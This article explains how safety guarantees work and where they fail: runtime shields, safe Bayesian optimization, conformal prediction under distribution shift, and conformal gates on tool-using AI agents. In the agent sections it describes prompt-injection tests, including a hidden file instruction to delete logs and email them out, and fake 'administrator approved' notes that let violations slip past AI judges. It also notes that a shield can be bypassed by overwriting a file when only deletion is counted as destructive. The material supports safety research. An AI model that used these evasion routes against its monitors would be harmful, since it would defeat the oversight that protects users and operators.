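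The shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of their probabilities. If the model includes a transition that can't happen, the list of states the agent might be in may become too long and the shield too cautious, but the agent will still avoid the forbidden states. That guarantee fails if the model omits a transition that can happen. For example, if the model only allows the robot to move one square per turn but it sometimes moves two, the shield may remove the robot's actual square from the list.

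The requirement is stricter if the shield must also ensure that the agent can always reach its goal. The model must then contain exactly the right transitions, because an exit that doesn't exist in the real system could make a dead end look safe. Carr and colleagues add that it is generally impossible to build a shield with the same hard guarantees from any weaker model.

With a correct model, the shield worked as well as the theory predicts. Averaged over the six tasks, an agent without a shield broke the safety rules in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and a shielded agent broke them in none. Giving an unshielded agent the list of possible states did not make it safe, because the list only covers the states it might be in now, and the agent still has to learn what its actions lead to. The shield could also be used temporarily to help the agent learn. When Carr and colleagues switched it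 off abruptly partway through training, there were 1,867 violations, but when they phased it out gradually, there were only 27.

A list of possible states can also come from a neural network that interprets sensor data. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) does this for a system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses conformal prediction to turn the network's estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows only actions that are acceptable for every state in the set. The result then depends on both exchangeability and the shield's model of the aircraft.

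### Certificates for agents that use tools

The same ideas now apply to language models that call software tools, for instance to read a file or send an email. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) presents a shield for such agents. According to the abstract, people must supply an abstraction and a list of possible outcomes for each action, and everything else comes from ordinary logs.

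The abstraction replaces the agent's whole transcript with a few yes-or-no facts. In the main experiment, an agent has to make an authorized change to files in a simulated computer system. The facts are whether the agent is in the protected directory, has permission to write, has obtained confirmation, and has already issued a destructive command. Each combination of facts is a state. For each state and tool, the engineers list every possible next state. As with the model that Carr and colleagues use, a missing entry breaks the guarantee, while an unnecessary one only makes the result more cautious.

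A program then counts in the logs how often each outcome occurred and allows for sampling error. Let n be the number of logged uses of a tool in a given state, which the researchers fix before looking at the data. Let k be the number of possible outcomes, R the number of combinations of state and tool, and δ the accepted chance that the whole calculation fails. The program assumes that the true probabilities may differ from the observed frequencies by a total of up to

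β = √((2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

For example, with n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064. This is the total error across both outcomes, so each probability can be off by up to half of it. If a bad outcome occurred in 10% of the logged cases, the program allows for a true probability of up to 13.2%. If the logs contain fewer than n uses, it allows for any probabilities over the listed outcomes.

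Next, the program works backwards from the harmful states. With no steps left, the risk V₀ is 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere. With t steps left, the risk in any other state s is

Vₜ(s) = max over a and q of Σ q(s′)Vₜ₋₁(s′),

where a is any tool that the shield permits in s, q is any set of probabilities that the logs allow for that tool, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The program withdraws permissions until the risk at the start is below a chosen budget, such as 5%. Because the formula takes the worst permitted tool at every step, the result holds for any agent behind the shield, and a company could replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

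A shield that permits only stopping and calling a human always meets the budget. Baheri and Wei call such a shield "safe and useless", so their program is designed to forbid as little as possible.

Unlike dynamic shielding, this shield blocks an untried action if the engineers have listed a harmful outcome for it, or an outcome that could lead to harm. In the file experiment, the logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent agent that never did anything dangerous. For comparison, Baheri and Wei built a shield that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities. It gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero and certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Their own shield stopped this adversary completely while forbidding only 4.2% of state-tool combinations. The logs didn't need to contain any failures because the engineers had already listed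 them.

They also tested the shield on a scripted agent and on three small open language models, each at two settings. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the logs and email them out. Without the shield, between zero and 84.7% of episodes ended in harm, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes did. Against the largest model, 31 of 39 attacks succeeded without the shield and none succeeded with it, and the model completed its task equally often either way. One of the smaller models completed 38.7% of its tasks with the shield, up from 3.3% without it, because a blocked command made it go back and ask for the confirmation it had skipped.

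These are good results, but Baheri and Wei built both test environments, so they knew which facts mattered. Listing those facts would be harder in a real company. For example, if the engineers have counted only "delete" as destructive, the certificate does not cover an agent destroying a log by overwriting it with an empty file. The proof also assumes that stopping is always safe and that the environment responds the same way whichever agent is acting.

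Baheri and Wei's main stated assumption is that the facts chosen for the abstraction contain everything in the transcript that helps to predict the next state. They test this by checking whether the outcome of an action also depends on the state before the current one. In the file system, they found no such dependence in any of the 15 combinations of state and tool with enough data to test. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, the test detected a dependence in 4 of 7 combinations, so it can catch a real mistake.

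A clean result proves little. The test covers only combinations that appear in the logs, and the file system has 96 in which the agent can still act. It also misses anything that depends on events further back. Adding the previous action to the test made it weaker, because it split the data into smaller groups. With the fact about confirmation deleted, this version found a problem in only 2 of the 7 combinations.

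Small violations could matter. Suppose the next-state probabilities for two transcripts with the same facts can differ by up to η, summed over all outcomes. Baheri and Wei prove that over T steps this raises the bound on the risk by at most Tη/2. Their file task lasts up to 10 steps, so a difference of only 0.01 could add 5 percentage points, which is the entire risk budget. The largest difference they measured was 0.08, but randomly shuffled data often produced larger ones, so a real difference of 0.01 could easily go unnoticed.

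## What happens when a safety guarantee depends on a number nobody can measure?

Developers usually guess the number, and the proof of safety then no longer covers what they have built. This happened with *safe Bayesian optimization*, a group of methods for tuning a machine by trying different settings while avoiding those that would damage it or hurt someone. Researchers have used these methods to tune robot controllers and adjust deep brain stimulation. Sui and colleagues introduced the original method, SafeOpt, in 2015.

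### How SafeOpt works

Suppose an engineer is tuning one dial on a drone's controller. Each setting x has a true performance score f(x), and a score below a limit h means a crash. The engineer doesn't know f, but each test flight gives a noisy reading of it at the setting tested. As with the robot in the corridor, the engineer must start with at least one setting known to be safe.

SafeOpt fits a *Gaussian process* to the readings. This statistical model gives a best estimate μ(x) of the score at every setting, and an uncertainty σ(x) that is small near the settings already tried and larger further away. SafeOpt assumes that the true score lies in the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x), where the number β controls the width. The lower end, ℓ(x), is the worst plausible score.

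The engineer also supplies a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how steeply the score can change. If two settings are a distance d apart, their scores differ by at most L × d. A new setting x′ counts as safe if some setting x already in the safe set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose the limit is 5, the worst plausible score at x is 9, and L is 2. Then every setting within 2 units of x is safe, because 9 − 2 × 2 = 5. SafeOpt then selects the safe settings that could be the best or could help enlarge the safe set. It tries the most uncertain of these and updates the model.

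The method is safe only if the intervals contain the true scores. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a formula for β that ensures this for all settings and all steps at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

β = ‖f‖ + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

Here R limits the strength of the noise, λ is the noise variance the model assumes, I is the identity matrix, and K is a table of how similar the tried settings are to one another. A computer can calculate the second term from these. The first term, ‖f‖, is the *norm* of f, the function the engineer doesn't know. The engineer has to supply an upper limit on this norm before the first test flight.

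### What the norm measures

Roughly speaking, the norm measures how wiggly a function is. To define it, the engineer first picks a *kernel*, a formula k(x, x′) for how closely the scores at two settings are related. A common kernel gives 1 for identical settings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so a graph of it around one setting looks like a bump. Adding up bumps of various heights produces a large family of functions, which mathematicians call a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. If the bumps have heights α₁, α₂ and so on, and sit at settings x₁, x₂ and so on, the norm of their sum is

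‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

A single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10. A row of 100 bumps of height 1 also has a norm of 10 if they are too far apart to overlap, because √100 = 10. An engineer who knows that the score never exceeds 1 may still not know how many bumps there are, and so may not know the norm.

Test flights can show that the norm is at least a certain size, but they can't rule out that it is larger. However many readings the engineer takes, the true curve could have a narrow spike between two of them, which would raise the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm, for example as a kind of energy that is higher for fast ripples than for slow waves. They found none that would let engineers work out an upper limit from what they typically know about a machine.

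### Guessing the number

As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had avoided the problem by setting β with a rule of thumb, some to 2 and others to 3 or 4. Turchetta and colleagues, whose exploration method also assumes that safety changes gradually, used 2. The older formulas for β often gave intervals so wide that the method could not explore at all. Setting β to a constant lets the method explore, but the proof no longer applies.

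To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10. They first tested the intervals alone, using 10,000 sets of noisy readings for each function. With β = 2, the intervals failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases on average. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, so β = 2 worked well for some functions and very badly for others.

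They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times per setting on one function, with a correct Lipschitz constant and a safe starting point. Setting β to 2 led to 2,862 runs that broke the safety limit. With the full formula and the true norm of 10, none did. But 1,338 runs broke the limit when the formula used a norm of 2.5, although the allowed failure probability δ was 1%, or about 100 runs.

Those figures come from the function with the most violations. The results for all 100 functions are less dramatic:

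| What SafeOpt used | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, norm set to 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, norm set to 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is 0% for a setting exactly at the safety limit and 100% for the best possible setting.

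The guarantee is supposed to hold for each machine separately. With the norm set to 2.5, the worst machine has a 13% risk of a violation, but the average violation rate is below 1%, so a developer who tested the method on many machines might wrongly conclude that the guarantee held.

Choosing a very high norm to be safe doesn't work well either. Even with the true norm, 30% of runs never got started, and doubling the norm raised this to 68%. With a high enough norm, SafeOpt would never try anything new, so its guarantee would hold only trivially.

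A developer could instead try several values of β and keep one that works. But SafeOpt is meant for machines that must not fail even once, and the clearest sign that β is too low is an accident. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant can be a useful rule of thumb, and researchers have reported successes with it on real robots. When a crash wastes only a few minutes, trial and error is a reasonable way to choose β, but the developer then can't cite the SafeOpt proof.

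### Relying on a limit to steepness

Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant called Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, which does not use the norm to decide what is safe. The engineer supplies a Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the noise never exceeds. After a reading y at setting x, a new setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof is that the true score at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L·d(x, x′), so the score at x′ is at least h. If the reading y is 10, the noise bound E is 1, L is 2 and the limit h is 5, every setting within 2 units of x is safe. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to try next, so a badly chosen β can waste test flights but can't cause a crash.

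On the 100 artificial functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs, and reached a final performance of 90.90%. It did better than SafeOpt run with the true norm, even though it used less information about the function.

LoSBO doesn't need the norm, though it still needs a Lipschitz constant, as SafeOpt did. But it makes a stronger assumption about noise. SafeOpt's formula allows noise that follows a bell curve, which has no maximum, whereas LoSBO needs a hard limit. LoSBO's assumptions are therefore not strictly weaker than SafeOpt's. LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's proof that the search will find the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they saw none in their experiments.

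A Lipschitz constant is easier to think about than a norm. It limits how much the score can change when an engineer turns a dial by one notch, and the engineer may be able to estimate that limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving the constant from physics or a detailed simulation, and say that engineers must judge case by case whether they can rely on it. But they call the norm currently "impossible to reliably bound" from established engineering knowledge.

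But measuring the constant L on the machine is no safer than measuring the norm. To find out how steep the function gets, the engineer would have to try settings where it is steep, and those settings would already have to be safe. The steepest part may also be right next to the dangerous settings. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) describe a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. If it starts 1 millimetre away and runs for 100,000 steps, it ends up less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from the target when a = 0.9999, and about 22 metres away when a = 1.0001. An engineer who had only tried values well below 1 would greatly underestimate L.

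The experiments with LoSBO don't test this risk. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions and added 10%, so the constant was always about right. They also tested LoSBO with wrong kernels, but its safety doesn't depend on the kernel. In the example with a reading of 10, suppose the true L is 4 but LoSBO uses 2. The score 2 units away could then be as low as 9 − 4 × 2 = 1, below the limit of 5, and LoSBO would still count that setting as safe.

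### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues point out that engineers may not know the Lipschitz constant or the noise limit either. They try to estimate the norm during the search instead. After each trial, a program generates 1,000 random functions, each a sum of bumps that fits the readings so far. It calculates their norms, discards some of the largest, and uses the largest remaining one as the upper limit. A neural network can raise this limit as an extra precaution, but the proof doesn't rely on it.

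With few readings, the random functions vary a lot and the limit is high. The limit falls as more readings narrow the possibilities. It also bounds how fast the score can change, so the engineer no longer has to supply a norm or a Lipschitz constant.

The proof assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same probability distribution. If so, the real norm is unlikely to be larger than nearly all of the 1,000 others. But a drone's performance curve does not come from a random number generator, as the random functions do. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption "implies a sampling oracle", meaning access to the real-world process that produces such functions, and that it amounts to a prior belief about the function.

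The program's settings still contain an assumption about the norm. In all the experiments, the random bumps have heights between −1 and 1. Doubling this range would roughly double the estimated norm while there are few readings. The engineer no longer guesses the norm directly, but someone still has to choose the range, which largely determines the first estimates.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low in 2 cases, while the theory allowed for about 20. That is a good result, but these functions were also random sums of bumps, so it is weak evidence of how well the estimate would work on real machines.

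The other experiments are more informative. On six simulated control tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, the new method improved performance without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt often broke the limit when the guess for the norm was low, sometimes by crashing the lander. When the guess was high, it mostly explored cautiously or not at all. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned the controller of a real pendulum on a rotating arm, and all 30 trials were safe.

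The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. At the paper's settings, there is at least a 90% chance that the norm estimate is high enough and, if it is, a 99% chance that the intervals hold. The whole search therefore has about an 89% chance of being safe (0.9 × 0.99), and this figure holds only with 99% confidence. Users can set a higher probability, but the search will then be more cautious.

### Starting from a cautious policy

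SafeOpt and its variants tune a handful of settings, but a policy for driving a car may be a neural network with thousands of them. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), therefore starts from a complete policy that is already safe but performs poorly, which developers can train in a simulator or on old data. SOOPER lets a new policy take over as long as there is enough room for error.

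Safety here means keeping the expected total cost of a run, such as the cost of hitting obstacles, within a budget d. Before each action, a program checks whether

c + γᵗQ < d,

where c is the cost so far and γᵗ makes later costs count for less. Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes this action and then hands control to the cautious policy. It includes a penalty for every step at which the program is unsure how the car will respond. Suppose the budget is 10 and the car has used 4. If γᵗQ is 5, the new policy may act, because the total is 9. If γᵗQ is 7, the cautious policy takes over.

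SOOPER's proof assumes that the cautious policy stays within the budget under every model of the car that is plausible at the start. This demands more than SafeOpt's safe starting point, because the developers must supply a policy that is safe for an entire run. The proof also still assumes known Lipschitz constants and a known limit on the norm, the number that caused the trouble before, though the norm is now that of the function that describes how the car moves.

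Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption about the norm in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their method learns how a machine moves during a single continuous run, while ensuring the machine can always return to a known safe region. In the abstract, they promise "provably safe operation" with high probability under unknown dynamics, without mentioning the norm. In their first numbered assumption, which they call standard, they require a known limit on the norm for each variable that describes the machine's state. Their simulated drone has six such variables, so an engineer would need six limits.

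In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues train several neural networks to predict the machine's movements and measure uncertainty by how much the predictions differ, instead of calculating a norm. This replaces the assumption about the norm with the assumption that the predictions differ wherever they are wrong. If all the networks make the same mistake, the penalty will be too small.

SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks in the main comparison, and on a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around three tyres. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as it did with the cautious policy alone.

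These experiments all began with a policy that was cautious enough. For the simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained it on machines whose physical properties, such as motor strength or pole length, varied within set ranges. Someone has to choose how wide those ranges are, and a real machine could fall outside them. Wider ranges make this less likely, but the policy then has to cope with more possible machines and may perform worse at first.

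A developer also has to choose how heavily to penalize uncertainty. The theorem gives a formula for this, but that formula contains β, which depends on the norm. When Wendl and colleagues varied the penalty in a simulation of a cart and pole, a larger penalty made the system keep to its budget more reliably but perform worse. SafeOpt users face the same tradeoff when they set β by hand.

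## Does a "distribution-free" guarantee hold when conditions change?

Distribution-free guarantees do not generally hold when conditions change. They usually come from conformal prediction, which avoids the guesswork of safe Bayesian optimization because developers calculate its threshold from data. That data can have any distribution, but the guarantee holds only if future cases follow the same one.

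### The rank argument

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Its doctors want a range that contains the true figure 90% of the time. The most common technique is *split conformal prediction*, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe. In this example it works as follows:

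1. The hospital sets aside 99 patients whose results it knows and whom it did not use to train the model. These are the calibration data.
2. It gives each of them a score, which is the distance between the model's prediction and the true result.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 6 mmHg, in the usual unit of blood pressure.
4. For each new patient, it reports the prediction plus or minus 6. If the model predicts a drop of 12, the range is 6 to 18.

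The proof starts by adding the new patient's score, still unknown, to the other 99. If all 100 patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, ignoring ties. The chance that it is among the 90 smallest is therefore 90/100. In that case it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the old scores, so the true result lies within the range. With n calibration scores and an accepted error rate of α, the hospital would take the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

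The argument relies on exchangeability only for the words "equally likely". The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be good, since a poor model only makes the ranges wider.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. For two coin tosses, according to *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), it requires only that heads-then-tails is as likely as tails-then-heads. If someone draws a coin from a bag of bent coins and tosses it repeatedly, the tosses are exchangeable because reordering the results doesn't change their probability, but they aren't independent, because the early tosses give information about how bent the coin is. Exchangeability does require every toss to have the same distribution, so swapping in a differently bent coin halfway through would break it.

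Changing hospitals can have the same effect. Suppose errors at the first hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 10 mmHg, so the 90th smallest of 99 is about 9. If errors at a second hospital are spread evenly between 0 and 20, a range of plus or minus 9 contains the true result only about 45% of the time. The calculation cannot detect this because it uses no results from the second hospital. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) state that nobody can guarantee the target coverage for arbitrary new distributions, and that exchangeability is difficult to verify.

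### An average over all patients

Even when nothing changes, the 90% is *marginal* coverage, an average over all the patients who might arrive. Barber and colleagues point out that the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25. If one patient in ten is under 25, ranges that miss all of these patients and cover everyone else have exactly 90% coverage. *Conditional* coverage would require at least 90% for each kind of patient. If X is what the hospital knows about a patient, Y is the true result and C(X) is the range, the two conditions are:

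- marginal: P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α
- conditional: P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for almost every x

The marginal guarantee also averages over the possible sets of calibration patients. A hospital that happens to pick 99 easy cases will get ranges that are too narrow. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that the gap between true coverage and the 90% target shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration patients. With 99 independent patients, the gap is typically about 3 percentage points.

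Conditional coverage would be much more useful to a patient, but no distribution-free method can provide it in a useful form when X is continuous, like an exact body weight. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showing that, for such an X, a method with conditional coverage for every distribution must produce ranges of infinite expected length at almost every value.

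Two hypothetical worlds show why. In the first, the drug lowers blood pressure by about 12 mmHg at every body weight. The second is identical except in a tiny band around 71.3 kg, where the effect is completely different. The band is so narrow that the calibration data almost certainly include nobody from it, so a patient in the band gets the same range in both worlds. To be right in both, the range must include both effects. The second effect could be any number, however medically absurd, because a distribution-free guarantee rules nothing out.

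The theorem does not apply to values of X that many patients share exactly. For example, a hospital that records only whether patients smoke could calibrate smokers and non-smokers separately. If results change smoothly with body weight, methods can also approach conditional coverage as the data grow.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, that the ranges reach the target coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A hospital that wants 95% coverage in each such group can aim for 99.5% overall. Even if all the misses fall in one group of 10%, the ranges will miss for only 0.5/10 = 5% of that group. This makes the ranges very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better for all such groups at once. Naming a limited set of groups in advance works better, though it takes more data.

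Averages can hide the same kind of problem in AI agents that use software tools. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can do more harm by changing an email's recipient than by changing its body. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analyze a safeguard that limits violations to 1% of all fields in an agent's commands. About 12% of the fields in their data specify a target, such as a recipient or an account. If all the violations fall there, they can affect about 8% of target fields (1% divided by 0.12). On one benchmark, a safeguard with an overall limit of 10% let violations through in only 2.9% of fields, but it blocked none of the attacked target fields.

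Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of field. With n calibration examples of one kind, the lowest violation rate they can certify is 1/(n + 1). They had at least 145 examples of target fields for each model, which is enough for a 1% limit. For passwords and other credentials, they never had more than 22, so the lowest possible limit was 1/23, or 4.3%. Their method pools kinds of field that are too rare to certify separately.

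### Kidney patients in two hospitals

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, gives an example of how far coverage can fall. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients in Vellore, India. For each new patient, conformal prediction returned a set that could contain "disease", "no disease", both or neither. Eniolade calibrated the sets on 60 of the Indian patients, aiming for 90% coverage, and then tested the models on patients from a hospital in Boston.

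| | Vellore test patients | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 61 | 97 |
| Share with kidney disease | About 62.5% | 23.7% |
| Types of input available | 24 | 17 |
| AUROC of the five models | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Coverage, with a target of 90% | 80 to 98% | 21 to 25% |

The sets gave doctors little sign of trouble. One of the models, a logistic regression, produced a set with a single answer for each Boston patient, and 23.7% of those answers were right. Exactly the same share of Boston patients had the disease, so a model that predicted disease for everyone would have been equally accurate.

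With 97 patients, chance could shift the measured coverage by perhaps 9 percentage points, far too little to explain the drop. But the study is weak evidence of how large the drop would be elsewhere. The Boston records are a public demonstration set with only 23 cases of the disease, and Eniolade describes the comparison as a stress test, not a validation. Eniolade filled in the seven missing inputs with typical values from India. The labels may also mean different things, since the Indian records came with a diagnosis, while Eniolade derived the Boston labels from a formula based on blood creatinine.

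Logistic regression also reached only 80% coverage in Vellore. Eniolade attributes this to the model's inaccurate probabilities, but the rank argument doesn't require accurate ones. With so few calibration and test patients, chance is a plausible explanation.

### A gate on an AI agent's tool calls

Exchangeability is especially hard to justify for AI agents. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several reasons, including that users adapt to earlier answers and companies update their models. An agent's actions also change the situation it faces next. So, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), applying split conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole task. Even if each of ten steps had only a 10% error rate, the errors could fall in different runs, so every run could contain an error.

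Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, offers a certificate that can cover a whole task. Before each tool call, an AI judge scores how likely the call is to break a policy, and a gate blocks any call that scores at or above a threshold. To set the threshold, developers collect examples of violations and sort the judge's scores for them. With 99 violations and an accepted miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 5th-lowest score. If the next violation is exchangeable with these 99, its chance of scoring below the threshold is 5/100. (Monitors for robot failures use conformal thresholds too.)

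Ray calls this a "distribution-free safety certificate", but it needs labelled failures that are exchangeable with the violations the agent will propose in use. Ray states this in the first numbered assumption, which the theorem refers to.

For a task of up to H steps, Ray divides the accepted risk by H. A 5% risk over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step, and calibrating to that level requires at least 399 labelled violations. With fewer, there is no usable threshold and the gate blocks everything, which satisfies the guarantee only trivially. Developers can avoid dividing by H by calibrating on whole tasks, but then whole tasks must be exchangeable.

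A shortage of violations led to this result in Ray's experiments. The AgentDojo benchmark supplied 35 violations, and Ray used about half of them for calibration. Calibration requires at least 19 for an accepted miss rate of 5%, so the gate blocked everything with all 23 judges. At an accepted miss rate of 10%, a gate with one of the judges missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests. Ray calls the block-all results vacuous and says more labelled violations would solve the problem.

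More data of the same kind would not help against an attacker who changes what violations look like. Ray gave each violation a short note claiming that an administrator had approved it. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the notes raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test.

The gate can also change what the agent does next. Ray proves this matters with a counterexample in which two agents behave identically until a gate blocks them. One then proposes something harmless, while the other may propose a new violation. The second agent needs more blocking, but a developer who has only records of the agents running without a gate can't tell them apart. A blocked agent may also try again in a way that looks unlike anything in the calibration data, and the certificate does not cover such attempts unless they are exchangeable with the labelled violations.

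Ray then ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate. With one judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. With another judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it, a net benefit too small to distinguish from chance. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with the gate as proof that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. In a larger test of 949 runs, the first gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

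### Certificates with a defined scope

Developers who want to use Ray's certificate must judge for themselves whether future violations will resemble the labelled ones. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, are more specific about what must stay the same. They certify AI judges that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. Four things about that other model must not change: its weights, how it picks words, its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer) and the distribution of prompts it receives. If a company edits the system prompt in a way that alters the responses, it must recalculate the certificate.

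Lamb and colleagues' bound combines the judge's error rate on independent labelled examples with a complexity penalty, which grows with the number of bits needed to describe the judge's fine-tuning. To reduce the penalty, they compress this description, in one case from 576 bits to 80. On a benchmark with about 300,000 examples, they could then certify, with 95% confidence, error rates of at most 16.9 to 22.6%, depending on the judge. With a standard kind of fine-tuning, the bound was 100%, so it guaranteed nothing.

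The certified error rate is again an average, and it combines missed harms and false alarms. If only 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that calls everything safe has an error rate of 2%. A company that mainly wants to avoid missing harmful responses would need a separate bound on misses.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use a narrower certificate for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded runs. A program scores the recordings for safety and selects those above a threshold as training data. People then label 200 recordings, drawn at random from the whole collection, as safe or unsafe. Suppose 30 of these fall within the selection, and at most 3 of the 30 are unsafe. If a quarter of a large selection were unsafe, the chance of finding so few would be about 4%. Haroon and Fleming accept a 10% risk of error, so they could certify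 that at most a quarter of the selection is unsafe.

Developers can make the sampling assumption true by drawing the labelled recordings at random from a fixed collection, but the certificate then covers only that collection. Haroon and Fleming promise "distribution-free guarantees for safe offline reinforcement learning" in their subtitle, but explain in the abstract that they certify the training set and not the policy the agent learns from it. The procedure issues no certificate when the evidence is too weak, and it issued one for only 4 of the 15 tasks. In experiments, the resulting policies stayed within their safety budgets on 12 tasks, but the guarantee does not cover this result.

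### Correcting for a change

A hospital that knows how its mix of patients will change can adjust the calibration. Suppose 20% of its calibration patients are elderly, but 60% of patients at a second hospital will be. It can give each elderly patient a weight of 60/20 = 3 and everyone else a weight of 40/80 = 0.5, then find the threshold from the weighted scores. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain that this *weighted conformal prediction* makes two assumptions. Patients with the same characteristics must have the same distribution of results at both hospitals, and the hospital must know the weights or estimate them very accurately. A drug that works differently in the second hospital's elderly patients would break the first assumption. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of patients missing from the calibration data.

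Correia and Louizos try to learn the weights from the new hospital's data without knowing any of its results. A classifier can score every possible answer for a patient, and the true answer's score must lie between the lowest and highest of these. Their method uses these limits to bound the loss of coverage, then chooses the weights that make the bound as small as possible. The bound can be loose, so a hospital may reduce its loss of coverage without getting back to 90%. A variant that worked well in their experiments uses narrower limits, which they found to hold in most cases but cannot guarantee.

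Gibbs and Candès take a different approach, called *adaptive conformal inference*, which makes no assumption about how the data arise. The method widens its ranges after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. If α is the accepted error rate, the rate αₜ that it aims for at step t changes by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. Since αₜ can't drift far outside the interval from 0 to 1, misses must settle at about one in ten. After T steps, the average error rate differs from α by at most

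(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

If α₁ is also 0.1, this is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. It performed well on all 12 stocks, while ranges with a fixed α clearly failed on at least four, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The guarantee holds for any data, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that it is weaker than the original one because it concerns only the average over a long stream. The method could miss many times in a row during a crisis and compensate by missing less often later. When αₜ falls below 0, it returns an infinite range, which always contains the true value but is useless. Gibbs and Candès also bounded the error over shorter periods, but with three extra assumptions,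 including that the size of the shift is known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes all three, but turning its result into a bound on coverage still requires assuming that coverage changes gradually as the method adjusts its target.

Adaptive conformal inference also needs the true answer after every prediction. With share prices, the answer arrives daily, but a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis, and when a gate blocks a tool call, there is no direct evidence of whether the call would have done harm. If a miss means a serious accident, the method can correct itself only after the accident.

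### Testing for a change

Developers can also monitor whether the conditions still hold. A program can rank each new case's score among the earlier scores, then simulate a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low. The program raises an alarm if the gambler reaches 100 units. If the data are exchangeable, the ranks are random and the bets are fair, so the chance of the alarm ever going off is at most 1%.

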